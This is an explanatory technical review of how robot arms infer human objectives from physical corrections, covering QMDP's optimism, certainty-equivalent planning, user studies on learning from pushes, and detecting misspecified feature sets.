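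QMDP requires far less computation than exact methods. Hauskrecht (2011) tested approximations on a maze with 20 rooms, six actions and eight possible observations in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. QMDP represents its solution with six linear functions of the belief, one per action. Starting from those six, a single step of an exact method can generate about 10 million functions. Many are redundant, but identifying them also takes a lot of computation, and none of the exact methods Hauskrecht tried could solve the maze.

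Knowing θ does not determine what the person will do next, so a designer must assume something about future pushes before computing the Q-values. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) list some options in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. The planner can sample the person's probable inputs, which is the standard form of QMDP, or use only the most probable input. It can also assume that the person stops and the robot finishes alone. This last assumption is what keeps Losey and colleagues' robot from relying on human help, although they credit QMDP.

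### Why the scores are optimistic

Javdani and colleagues, who also call the method hindsight optimization, derive it by swapping two operations. Let C(π, θ) be the expected cost of following policy π when the person's objective is θ. The exact problem and the approximation are then:

Exact: min over π of E_θ[C(π, θ)]

Approximate: E_θ[min over π of C(π, θ)]

In the exact problem, the robot must pick one policy to follow whatever θ turns out to be, and that policy can respond only to evidence the robot receives. The approximation lets the robot pick the best policy for each θ separately, as if it already knew θ. Under any given θ, no policy can have a lower cost than the best policy for that θ. Averaging over θ preserves this inequality, so the approximate cost is never higher than the true optimal cost. With rewards instead of costs, the approximate reward is never lower than the true optimum.

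Hauskrecht gives the same reason in terms of information. A decision-maker cannot do better by knowing less, so the value of the fully observed problem must be at least as high as that of the partly observed one. QMDP is slightly less optimistic than assuming full knowledge from the start, because the robot must choose its present action without knowing the state and is assumed to know it only for later actions. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey, therefore describes the QMDP value as a tighter upper bound than the value of the underlying MDP.

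Overestimating every action's value by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking of actions stays the same. QMDP fails when it overestimates some actions more than others.

### Waiting forever between two shelves

Suppose the robot has to put the mug on one of two shelves, and only the person knows which. The shelves are equally likely, and later rewards count in full. Putting the mug on a shelf ends the task, with a reward of 10 for the right shelf and 0 for the wrong one. The robot can also wait, which has a reward of −0.5 and reveals nothing. Or it can probe, perhaps by moving towards one shelf to see how the person reacts, which has a reward of −1 and reveals the right shelf.

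QMDP assumes that, whatever the robot does now, it will know which shelf is correct at the next step and will then earn 10. Waiting therefore scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, and probing scores 10 − 1 = 9. Choosing either shelf now scores 0.5 × 10 = 5.

| Action now | QMDP score | True value if the robot acts optimally afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Probe | 9 | 9 |
| Choose either shelf | 5 | 5 |

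The robot waits. Its belief has not changed, so the scores are the same at the next step and it keeps waiting forever. After 20 steps it has lost as much as the right shelf was worth. Under the full POMDP solution, the robot probes, puts the mug on the right shelf and earns 9.

QMDP gives the correct scores for probing and for choosing a shelf, but it overrates waiting. It assumes that the robot will know the right shelf after any action, and waiting is the only action after which the robot still needs that information but doesn't have it. Because the formula has no term for what the robot will observe, it compares waiting with probing only by their immediate rewards. A probe that was broken and revealed nothing would still score 9.

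The robot still learns from whatever it happens to observe. If the person nudged the mug towards the left shelf while the robot was waiting, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of that shelf, and the robot would put the mug there once the probability passed 0.95. But the robot will not take an action just to gather evidence.

*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops et al., 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent must guess which of two equally likely states it is in. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. Waiting gives no reward or information and has a 20% chance of switching the state. Later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The best policy is to guess immediately, for an expected reward of 0.5, but QMDP values waiting at 0.95, nearly twice the expected reward any policy can achieve.

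In both problems one useful action would have been enough, but sometimes an agent has to take several steps before it learns anything. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) describes a small problem by Parr and Russell in which the agent starts in one of two states that look identical. One action leads to a reward from the first state and a penalty from the second, and another action does the reverse. The agent can instead take a third action twice, which brings it back to where it was but shows it a distinguishing sign on the way. This detour changes only the agent's belief, and only after two steps, so a planner that assumes it will know its state after one step has no reason to take the detour.

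### When QMDP gathers information anyway

QMDP can sometimes take informative actions, as Hauskrecht points out, although it is often said never to do so. If the robot in the shelf problem could not wait, it would have to either probe, with a score of 9, or choose a shelf, with a score of 5, so it would probe. A robot that already knew which shelf to choose would never probe, but QMDP selects the probe here because probing postpones a risky decision, and it would select a broken probe just as readily.

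This helps explain why QMDP often does well in practice. Sutton and Barto remark in the lecture slides *Partial Observability* that it can work surprisingly well in many cases despite its assumption. The slides also describe the tiger problem, a standard test in which one door hides a tiger and the other a reward. The agent can listen, at a small penalty, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

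Suppose the payoffs are the same as for the shelves: 10 for the right door, 0 for the wrong one, and a penalty of 1 for each listen. QMDP scores listening at 9, so it listens until one door has a probability above 0.9 of being right. One sound raises the probability to 0.85 and a second that agrees raises it to 0.97, so QMDP listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. It scores 7.0 on average. The best policy opens a door after one sound and averages 7.5, while guessing without listening averages 5. QMDP listens too much because it scores every listen as though it would remove all doubt, but it still gains 2 of the 2.5 points that listening can add.

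The danger is therefore greatest when the robot can delay the decision with little penalty but gains no evidence by doing so. A robot arm can usually do this by slowing down or hovering.

### Delaying the answer

Hauskrecht's fast informed bound reduces this optimism by assuming that the agent learns the state later, only after it has chosen its next action. The agent can base that choice on what it has observed. In the shelf problem, a robot that waits must then choose again without knowing the shelf, and its best choice is to wait again. Two waits lower the score by 1, so waiting now scores 9, the same as probing, and the robot no longer prefers either action.

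Krale and colleagues go further by revealing the state after a delay of two steps. In their guessing problem, with the same discount factor of 0.95, the estimated value of waiting is 0.76 with a one-step delay, and that of waiting twice before guessing is 0.61 with a two-step delay. Both are closer to the true 0.5, but still above it. These estimates improve because the state may switch during the delay, which makes the delayed information less useful. In the mug problem, the person's objective θ stays constant, so delayed information about it is as useful as current information, and a longer delay would not improve the estimate.

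A robot could also plan with its real belief for a few steps and use QMDP scores only for the steps after that. Looking two steps ahead in the shelf problem gives 8.5 for waiting and 9 for probing, so the robot probes. Hauskrecht found that looking ahead tended to improve control in the maze but slowed the agent's reactions. The delay would be much worse for an arm, because each step of lookahead has to consider the possible pushes after every torque. In the coarse description used earlier, that is about 4.8 million combinations, and the reason for using QMDP was to avoid this calculation.

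### Planning for an arm in motion

Because Q-values are too slow to compute for a seven-joint arm, Losey and colleagues plan for the MAP estimate θ̂ alone, and replace the policy with a single trajectory from start to goal:

ξ_r = the trajectory ξ that maximises θ̂·Φ(ξ)

A standard trajectory optimiser can solve this. The robot tracks the result with impedance control, and recomputes the whole trajectory after each correction.

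A policy would give the best action from any arm position, whereas a trajectory covers only one route. If a person pushes the arm far from that route, the robot pulls it back, even if a better route to the goal starts from the arm's new position.

Planning for the most probable objective can also go wrong when a mistake under a less probable one would be serious. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person does not mind the coffee passing over a laptop and a 40% chance that they mind a great deal. Crossing the laptop carries a penalty of 10 if they mind and 0 otherwise, and going round it always carries a penalty of 1. QMDP goes round, because the average penalty is 4 for crossing and 1 for going round. A planner that considers only the most probable objective crosses the laptop. Spaan notes that such a planner completely ignores the uncertainty in its belief. Losey and colleagues' arm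 avoids this error if its belief really is the Gaussian described earlier, because the most probable value of a Gaussian is also its average, but a robot choosing from a short list of separate objectives could still make it.

Acting on a single estimate as though it were certain is called certainty equivalence, and it is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. For other systems, including those with a fixed hidden parameter such as θ, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) bound how much worse it can perform than the optimal policy in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*. Their bound grows with the expected error in the estimate and with how sensitive the costs and dynamics are to the hidden quantity.

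The mug example shows why small errors in the robot's estimate may do little harm. In the first section's comparison, the high path scored 0.9 for shortness and 0.2 for closeness to the table, and the low path scored 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose the person gives shortness a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of 0.4, but the robot estimates the second weight as 0.2. The robot chooses the high path, which is worth 0.98 to the person, when the low path is worth 1.02. The loss is only 0.04 because an error this small can change the decision only when the paths are nearly equal in value.

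The bound is less reassuring when the robot must act to get evidence. Bozkurt and colleagues measure the estimation error over the worst possible history. In the shelf problem, that is a history in which the robot never probes, so its error never shrinks. They also note that a certainty-equivalent policy will never choose a penalized action that reveals the true state, even when the information would be worth the penalty.

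With these shortcuts, a robot facing the two shelves would fail differently. It would assume one shelf was the right one and put the mug there immediately, earning 5 on average. A robot using QMDP waits because it plans as if it were about to learn everything, whereas a robot using the trajectory planner guesses because it plans as if it would learn nothing. Each trajectory is an **open-loop** plan, meaning it does not depend on future observations. The robot replans after a push, but it does not account for this when choosing the trajectory.

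*Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) proves that an action's true value lies between the value computed with an open-loop policy and the value computed with a policy that sees the full state. If the lower bound for one action is above the upper bounds for all the others, a planner can choose that action without solving the POMDP. In the shelf example, the simplest versions of these bounds put the value of waiting between 4.5 and 9.5 and the value of probing between 4 and 9. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the planner would still have to reason about observations.

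### What the 2021 simulation measured

These shortcuts increased regret in the small simulation described in the last section, where Losey and colleagues compared their real-time method with full QMDP. When the simulated person followed the observation model, normalised regret was 0.62 for the real-time method and 0.55 for QMDP.

The researchers also ran the comparison with a simulated person who did not follow the observation model but guided the robot back to the preferred path whenever it strayed beyond a set distance. With this person, QMDP learned θ faster and again had the lower regret, because the person had to correct it at one fewer time step.

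The comparison somewhat favored the real-time method. Losey and colleagues chose its learning rate, α, so that its first update would match the QMDP belief when the person followed the observation model. This sensibly kept the two methods consistent, but an engineer setting α on a real arm has no QMDP solution to match.

The benchmark, which Losey and colleagues introduce as an optimal offline solution to their formalism, is optimal only if θ becomes known after one step. The gap of 0.07 therefore measures the combined effect of the MAP estimate, the single trajectory and the simplified observation model. It does not measure what the robot loses by never acting to gather information, because neither method does so. That loss may have been small in this simulation, since the person guiding the robot supplied a correction whenever it strayed too far. Measuring it would have required a full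 POMDP solution as the benchmark and a task in which the robot could give up some immediate reward for evidence it would not otherwise get.

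## How well do robots learn from real people's corrections?

The regret figures in the last section came from simulated people, whose pushes followed rules the researchers wrote. Real people misjudge where the arm is heading and tilt a cup while trying to lower it. Researchers have therefore tested whether learning from pushes still helps when real people push the arm.

### Learning compared with springing back

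Bajcsy and colleagues recruited ten people at UC Berkeley, aged 18 to 34 and all with technical backgrounds. In three tasks, a seven-joint arm carried a cup incorrectly, either tilting it enough to spill a full one, carrying it too high above the table, or passing it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used only impedance control. Both robots yielded to a push in the same way, but only the learning robot changed its plan.

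The experimenters chose the objective instead of using participants' own preferences, so they had a known θ to measure against. They showed each person the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to guide the robot along the desired path with as little contact as possible. The robot's learning problem was easy because it had only two features, path length and the one whose weight was wrong in that task. It had a single weight to learn, so it could hardly attribute a push to the wrong feature.

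With the learning robot, people pushed with less total force and for less time, and the robot did the task better. The researchers tested each difference with an F statistic, which compares the variation between the two robots with the remaining variation and is close to 1 when there is no real difference. The F statistic was 86.3 for force, 75.5 for contact time and 21.9 for task cost, all with p below 0.0001.

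These values probably overstate the certainty. Ten people doing three tasks twice with two robots makes 120 trials. The tests have 116 residual degrees of freedom, as they would if all the trials were unrelated, but each person did 12 of them. The task cost also covers only the feature that needed correcting, so it would not penalize a robot for avoiding the laptop by a needlessly long route.

The survey does not have the first problem, because each person gave one set of answers per robot. The scores below are averages on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

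| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response did not surprise me | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are large and significant, but neither measure of predictability differed significantly (p = 0.82 and 0.37). The researchers had expected people to find the learning robot more predictable, but an arm that always springs back is also easy to anticipate. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning robot seemed to "fall into another mode". The planner may explain this, because in the first section's example the best path switched from high to low when the weight on closeness passed one third. A push that raises the weight from 0.20 to 0.25 would not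 change the path, while an equal push that raises it from 0.30 to 0.35 would change the whole route.

People also did slightly better on their second attempt with impedance control, but not with the learning robot. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to.

The study is good evidence that a robot should change its plan after a push, but weaker evidence for this particular way of changing it, because the impedance robot used for comparison could not improve no matter how people pushed it.

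### Learning compared with bending the path

A simpler robot could keep the path that the push has bent, without inferring an objective. In simulation, Losey and colleagues found that this robot needed more corrections than the learning robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. They contradict themselves about effort, writing in one sentence of their results that the person worked harder with the learning robot, but in the figure caption and the conclusion of the same passage that the person worked less. The sentence is probably a slip, because the simulated person pushed only when the robot strayed too far from the preferred path, and the learning robot needed fewer corrections.

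In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) made a similar comparison with twelve people and a three-joint wrist robot. One version of the robot gave up control during a push and then returned to its old path. Another bent the path locally. The third learned from each push by directly changing a few parameters that its designer had used to describe the path, without using a reward function.

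A simulation of a robot stirring in a circle shows how the rule works. The robot's vertical position at time t is c + r cos t, where c is the height of the centre and r is the radius. If the person pushes up when the robot is at the top, the circle may be too low or too small, so the rule raises c and r by the same amount. If the person then pushes down equally hard at the bottom, where cos t is −1, the rule lowers c and raises r again. The two pushes leave the centre where it started and make the circle larger, which is what someone pushing outwards at both ends would want. The robot doesn't need to replan, so an update took 0.022 milliseconds in this simulation, compared with 86 milliseconds for a method that replanned the path.

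With real people, the learning robot had a lower task cost, less contact time and smoother motion than both the robot that bent its path and the robot that gave up control, whether the original path was far off or nearly right. People rated the ease of correcting the learning robot at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.4 for the path-bending robot. When the path was right but its timing was wrong, the learning robot again had a lower task cost and less contact time than the path-bending robot, but it did not differ significantly from the robot that gave up control on either measure. Participants had to match both the rhythm and the phase of a repeating motion, so they kept speeding the robot up and slowing it down.

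Participants in this study found the learning robot more predictable, rating it 5.8 against 4.0 and 3.7. This differs from the Berkeley result, but the conditions also differed. Here, a screen showed people the correct path and the robot's current position throughout, and they practised with each robot on each task before the recorded trials. The robot also adjusted its path directly, without a planner that could switch to a different route.

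Path parameters describe only a path, so they don't transfer to new settings as feature weights can. For example, a robot can apply a learned weight on closeness to tables to a second table, but not the learned radius of a circle. Losey and O'Malley also acknowledge that replanning may already be fast enough without their shortcut when a task has only two or three features.

Bending the path is reasonable when the robot's objective is fine but it lacks a fact about the scene. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025) considers an arm that helps take computers apart and whose camera cannot see an obstacle. A person who sees the obstacle gives the arm a brief push, and the arm goes around it.

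Their arm has no touch sensors, so it uses the torque residuals described earlier to work out where and how hard the person pushed. A push on one link loads the joints between that link and the base but has little effect on the joints further out, so the last joint with a significant residual identifies the link. The arm then searches along that link for the contact point and force that best reproduce the residuals.

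In a test with five contacts, the average torque error was 0.665 newton-metres, equivalent to about 1.3 newtons acting half a metre from a joint. Song and colleagues calculated this error by comparing the measured torques with those implied by the estimated force, but the arm had estimated the force by fitting it to those same measurements. The result therefore shows that the model fits, but the estimated force or its location could still be wrong, because a somewhat larger force slightly nearer the joint could produce similar torques.

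The arm then shifts its path in the direction of the push, in proportion to the force up to a limit. A harder push also bends a longer stretch of the path. If the bend is 10 centimetres at its midpoint, it is 5.6 centimetres a quarter of the way along and zero at both ends, so the arm always rejoins its original route. The arm averages the force over short windows and responds only to changes from one window to the next. This keeps it from counting one long push as many separate ones, an error described earlier.

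The researchers report three demonstrations and no study with multiple participants. In two demonstrations, a single push moved the arm past a computer case, sideways around an upright one and upward over one lying flat. The other took four pushes. The person pushed early, pushed twice more to be sure the arm would clear the case, and then pushed down to bring it back sooner because the third push had been so strong. The researchers set the arm's sensitivity by hand and want it to adapt to each user. A robot that did learn an objective might mistake a push around one hidden case for a lasting preference about where to move.

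### When a push changes too much

The robot in the ten-person study had only one weight to learn. A robot with more weights can learn things the person did not mean to teach, which Losey and colleagues call **unintended learning**. In an earlier example, the downward push also tilted the cup, so the robot lowered the weight on keeping it upright. The person may have to correct the tilt later, and that correction can also have side effects.

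Their remedy is to assume that a person means to change only one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only its weight. That push changed closeness to the table by 0.6 and uprightness by only −0.1, so the weight on uprightness now stays at 1:

(0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0) = (0.3, 1)

The person can still change several features during the task, because the robot chooses again at every time step.

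The rule simplifies a more careful calculation, in which the robot would work out how its best path would change if only one feature's weight changed, and repeat this for each feature. Lowering the mug, for instance, might also make the path longer. The robot would then choose the feature whose predicted changes best match the push. Calculating these predictions takes too long during contact, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. They also scale the features to be equally sensitive, since otherwise the largest change might only reflect the choice of units.

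The rule works when the intended change is larger than the accidental one. Suppose a push meant to increase closeness raises it by 0.2 but accidentally lowers uprightness by 0.3. The rule lowers the weight on uprightness to 0.85 and leaves the weight on closeness at 0, so the robot learns only the accidental change, whereas the original rule would at least have raised the weight on closeness to 0.1. The rule also misses one of the intended changes if the person meant to change both features with one push.

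Losey and colleagues first tried the rule on a simulated person who wanted coffee carried closer to the table and did not care how near it came to their body. When this person pushed perfectly, the robot behaved the same whether it updated one weight or all of them. The researchers then added random errors and a tendency to pull the cup towards the body. Over 100 simulations, the person corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one, a reduction of about a third. However, the simulated person made just the kind of mistake that the rule was designed to ignore.

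### A study with two things to correct

The researchers then tested both rules with twelve people at UC Berkeley, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. The arm took a cup from the participant and put it on a table. Its reward had three features: path length, distance from the table and cup angle. In the easier task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the harder one it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers again set the objective and showed people the desired path. They also explained how each robot learned, but not how to teach it.

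The table compares updating one weight at a time with updating all of them. The middle three rows describe the path the robot would plan using its final weights.

| | Only the height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Regret | No improvement | Lower |
| Error in distance from the table | Larger | Smaller |
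| Error in cup angle | Smaller | Smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

When only the height was wrong, learning one feature at a time helped keep the already correct cup angle from changing, but the robot learned the height significantly less well than when it updated every weight (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues call this surprising. One possible reason is that whenever a push changed the angle more than the height, the robot discarded the evidence about height. Updating every weight would have used that evidence, but also the unintended change in angle. They suggest that learning one feature at a time becomes more useful as there is more to teach.

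The better weights on the harder task did not clearly lead to a better motion. Averaged over both tasks, the choice of learning rule had no significant effect on the regret of the motion the arm carried out. It also did not significantly affect how long people pushed or how much force they used. The researchers had predicted improvements in all three, and the simulation had suggested a large reduction in corrections.

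One reason may be that the person's hand also moves the arm. If someone holds the cup at the right height all the way to the table, the executed motion can have low regret even when the robot has learned the wrong weights. The final weights also come too late to affect most of a short task. They might help more on a longer task or the next time the robot carries a cup, but the study did not test this. With twelve participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

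The rule's effect on the regret of the executed motion also varied significantly between the two tasks, so the average could combine a benefit on one with a harm on the other. The safest conclusion is that the rule improved what the robot had learned by the end of the harder task, but was not shown to reduce the work of the person teaching it.

People noticed some of the improvement. They said the robot that updated one weight was better at learning what they meant (p = 0.031) and left them less to undo (p < 0.01). They did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it or find its mistakes significantly easier to reverse.

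### Corrections that only make sense together

A robot that updates only one weight after a push treats the push's side effects as noise. But sometimes the person knows about a side effect and plans to fix it with the next push, as in Li and colleagues' task with two arms and a bag of groceries.

The method works because it compares the whole sequence of pushes with the best one available under each objective. A person can move only one arm at a time, so even someone who cares a great deal about the bag will squeeze or stretch it a little. Because the best available sequence also distorts the bag, a small squeeze is little evidence that the person doesn't mind crushed groceries.

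Nine people each corrected the two arms in five episodes. The researchers recorded the corrections and compared three ways of interpreting them. The robot had to identify the right objective from a list of three, so guessing would succeed about 33% of the time.

| Method | Correct objective |
|---|---|
| Score the whole sequence | 82.2% |
| Compare only the final path with the original | 53.3% |
| Treat every push as independent | 31.1% |

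With 45 episodes, these percentages correspond to 37, 24 and 14 correct answers. Treating the pushes as independent did no better than guessing. In some cases, that method gave the right objective a high probability early, then lowered it as more corrections arrived.

The researchers designed the task so that no single push could fix it, which favours their method. In a separate experiment, 15 people used arrow keys to guide simulated robots in a web browser. Looking only at the final path was about as accurate as scoring the sequence of corrections when there was one robot to correct, but much less accurate when there were two that had to keep formation. Scoring the sequence also requires the robot to wait until the corrections are over, so it cannot use what it learns during the current task.

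These figures measure how well each method interpreted the corrections, not how much effort people would save if the robot arms acted on each interpretation.

### The moments before a correction

All the learning rules so far begin when the person touches the robot. By then the person has usually been watching for some time, and their decision to step in depends on what they saw. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier methods assume both that people correct a robot only when its objective differs substantially from theirs and that they can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary.

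Both assumptions are doubtful. In this experiment, 120 people supervised a seven-joint arm as it picked up and placed objects, and could intervene at any point. Wang and Fitzgerald, who reuse the data to study temporal preferences, note that people's decisions to intervene do not always match whether the robot is succeeding. An intervention is better evidence of how the motion looked to the person than of whether the robot was going to fail.

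Their method learns a value function, V, which scores the robot's motion at each moment. It learns from pairs of moments in which one should score higher than the other. The model gives each moment a 50% chance of being preferred when their values are equal, and gives the higher one an 84% chance when the difference is 0.1.

The researchers tried two ways of making pairs from a correction itself. One compares the average value of the corrected motion with that of the motion it replaced. The other divides both motions into 30 matching points and compares them point by point. For the period before the correction, they tried assuming either that the motion looks a little worse at each step until the person intervenes, or that it improves up to a peak and then gets worse.

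The researchers tested the model on corrections held back from training. In one test, the model inferred where the person wanted the object to go, from a grid of positions one centimetre apart. The researchers measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match a target distribution centred on the true goal. In the other test, the model predicted how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The table gives results from when the researchers were choosing the model's settings.

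| Source of the pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned motion, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Corrected and planned motion, as averages | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peak, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The point-by-point comparison probably found the goal better than the averages because an average hides where the two motions differ. The steady-decline model was second best at finding the goal, even though it used no data on what the person did after stepping in. A model that combined the point-by-point comparison with the steady decline did well on both tests, but on neither test was it significantly better than the stronger of those two models alone.

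When the researchers shuffled the order of the values leading up to a correction, the combined model's predictions became significantly worse, so the model was using how the values changed over time as well as how low they were. It did about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data as on people whose corrections were, which matters for a robot that will meet new users.

The other methods use a weighted sum of features as a reward. When the point-by-point method used one instead of a small neural network, its error in finding the goal rose from 0.073 to 1.574. This suggests that people's judgements of a moving arm can be too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. The features here describe motion, such as how directly the arm is heading for the goal, so a weighted sum may still work for features that involve mugs and tables.

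Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used these values to control a robot. Training their model also required the true goal of each example, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not have. All 876 motions in their data ended in a correction, so the prediction test does not show how often the model would predict a correction from someone who was content to let the robot continue.

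## What if the robot's list of possible objectives leaves out the right one?

Every update rule so far assumes that some setting of the robot's weights matches what the person wants. Suppose the mug's path crosses a laptop, and the robot has features for shortness and for closeness to the table but none for laptops. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. The push also lowers the arm a little and makes the route longer, so the intended path scores 0.3 more than the plan on closeness and 0.2 less on shortness. With α = 0.5, the update is:

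(0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.3, −0.2) = (0.15, 0.9)

A second push like this brings the weights to (0.3, 0.8). The weight on closeness is now more than a third of the weight on shortness, and the first section's comparison showed that the low path is better than the high one above that ratio. The robot therefore lowers the mug but still carries it over the laptop.

Updating only one weight, the earlier remedy for unintended learning, doesn't help here. The robot would choose closeness, which changed most, and raise its weight by the same amount.

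*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example. A person pushes a robot arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also brings the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

### Why a full belief does not help

A robot that keeps a full belief over θ makes the same mistake, because Bayes' rule only compares the objectives on the robot's list. Suppose the sideways push has a probability of 0.002 if the person wants the mug low and 0.001 if they don't mind the height. Both probabilities are tiny, which suggests that neither objective is right. But when the robot rescales its belief to sum to one, it keeps only their ratio, 2 to 1. Five such pushes raise the odds that the person wants the mug low from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a probability of 78%.

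The belief can show which hypothesis fits best, but not whether any fits well. A robot that chose its actions to test its hypotheses would have the same limitation.

### Estimating whether any objective explains the push

The remedy is for the robot to estimate both θ and β, the number that describes how rational a person's pushes are, instead of fixing β. If a push looks almost random under every objective on the list, the estimate of β is low, and the right objective may be missing. A low β also limits how much the robot learns wrongly, because the push then barely changes its belief about θ.

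When the robot learns from complete demonstrations, it has time to do this calculation in full. In their 2020 journal paper, Bobu and colleagues used 19 settings of the weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup past a laptop. When the robot had a feature for the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right weights. When people kept the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its belief was concentrated on the lowest values of β and spread almost evenly over all the settings of the weights.

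The full calculation is too slow during a push, so the 2018 method looks at wasted effort instead. Let u_h* be the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features just as much as the real push, u_h. The wasted effort is W = ‖u_h‖² − ‖u_h*‖². The probability of the real push is then proportional to β^(k/2) × exp(−βW), where k is the number of dimensions in a push. The value of β that makes this probability largest is:

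β̂ = k / 2W

Suppose a push is a force in only two directions, vertical and sideways, so k = 2, and height is the only feature. Someone who wants the mug lower might push 3 newtons down and 1 newton sideways. The sideways force doesn't change the height, so W is 1 and β̂ is 1. Someone moving the mug away from a laptop might push 1 newton down and 10 newtons sideways, so W is 100 and β̂ is 0.01.

The robot turns β̂ into a number w between 0 and 1, the probability that its features can explain the push, and scales the update by it:

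θ̂ ← θ̂ + α w (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

If w is 1, this is the ordinary rule. If w is 0.1, the first laptop push raises the weight on closeness to 0.015 instead of 0.15. To calculate w, the robot needs to know which values of β̂ are typical of pushes it can explain and which are typical of pushes it can't. Bobu and colleagues estimated these values for each feature by telling people what to correct and recording their pushes.

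Those recordings came from 12 people, who each corrected the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The researchers calculated β̂ as if the robot had different sets of features. It was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). But these figures imply that having the right feature accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. The values are heavily skewed, so that percentage may understate how useful β̂ is. Still, a difference in averages doesn't show how often the robot would misjudge a single push.

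A second study tested the method during learning. Twelve people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, both when the robot had the relevant feature and when it did not. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had lower regret than one that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.9991).

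Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot. The reported p-value of 0.0046 doesn't match F(1,7) = 9.15, which would give about 0.02, but both are below the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants did not feel that the cautious robot understood the task better, which makes sense because it had only avoided learning something false. If the cup was at the wrong angle, the person still had to hold it upright.

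### When a clumsy push looks like a missing feature

Suppose a person wants the mug lower but can reach the arm only from the side, and pushes 1 newton down and 10 sideways. This is the same push as the one away from the laptop, so β̂ is again 0.01. The robot mostly ignores the push, even though it has the feature it needs to learn what the person wants.

The formula also penalizes harder pushes. If the person who pushed 3 newtons down and 1 sideways pushes three times as hard in the same direction, the wasted effort is nine times as large and β̂ falls from 1 to 0.11. A person who pushes harder because the robot did not respond will seem less rational, even if their aim is just as good.

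Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. For example, the robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. In the demonstrations, most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot inferred that they were acting irrationally, even though it had the right feature. It recovered the right objective only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

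The opposite error is more dangerous because the robot confidently learns the wrong objective. If a person pushes the mug straight down to get it under a lamp, the push wastes no effort, and a robot with no lamp feature concludes that the mug belongs near the table. Something similar happened when people kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid it, so combining all the demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

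Adding features in advance makes it harder to detect that the right objective is missing, because a longer list offers more ways to explain any push. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the robot needs many varied inputs, so that no single wrong objective can fit them all. A robot carrying a mug, however, may get only two or three pushes.

When β̂ is low, the robot can ignore the push and continue, or stop and ask the person about it. If it ignores the push, the person has to keep correcting it, as with impedance control. Asking interrupts the task, but the answer can show whether the push was clumsy or the robot was missing a feature.

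### Asking the person to teach the feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) designed a robot that requests **feature traces** when β̂ falls below a threshold. These are movements along which the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach the robot about the laptop, a person places the arm above the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance feels safe, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

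The robot uses the traces to train a small neural network that gives every arm position a value between 0 and 1. Each point on a trace should have a higher value than every later point, so a trace of average length, 39 points, provides 741 comparisons. Ten traces provide more than 7,000, though many add little because neighbouring points are so similar. The training also encourages all the starting points to have similar values, and all the end points to do the same, so that the traces share one scale. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the original push to update that weight.

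The researchers compared this method, FERL, with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Using a real seven-joint arm, an expert provided up to ten traces for FERL and up to ten demonstrations for the network. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), although the demonstrations contained more points. One reason may be that a trace starts over the laptop, while a good demonstration never goes there and so provides no direct evidence of how bad that would be.

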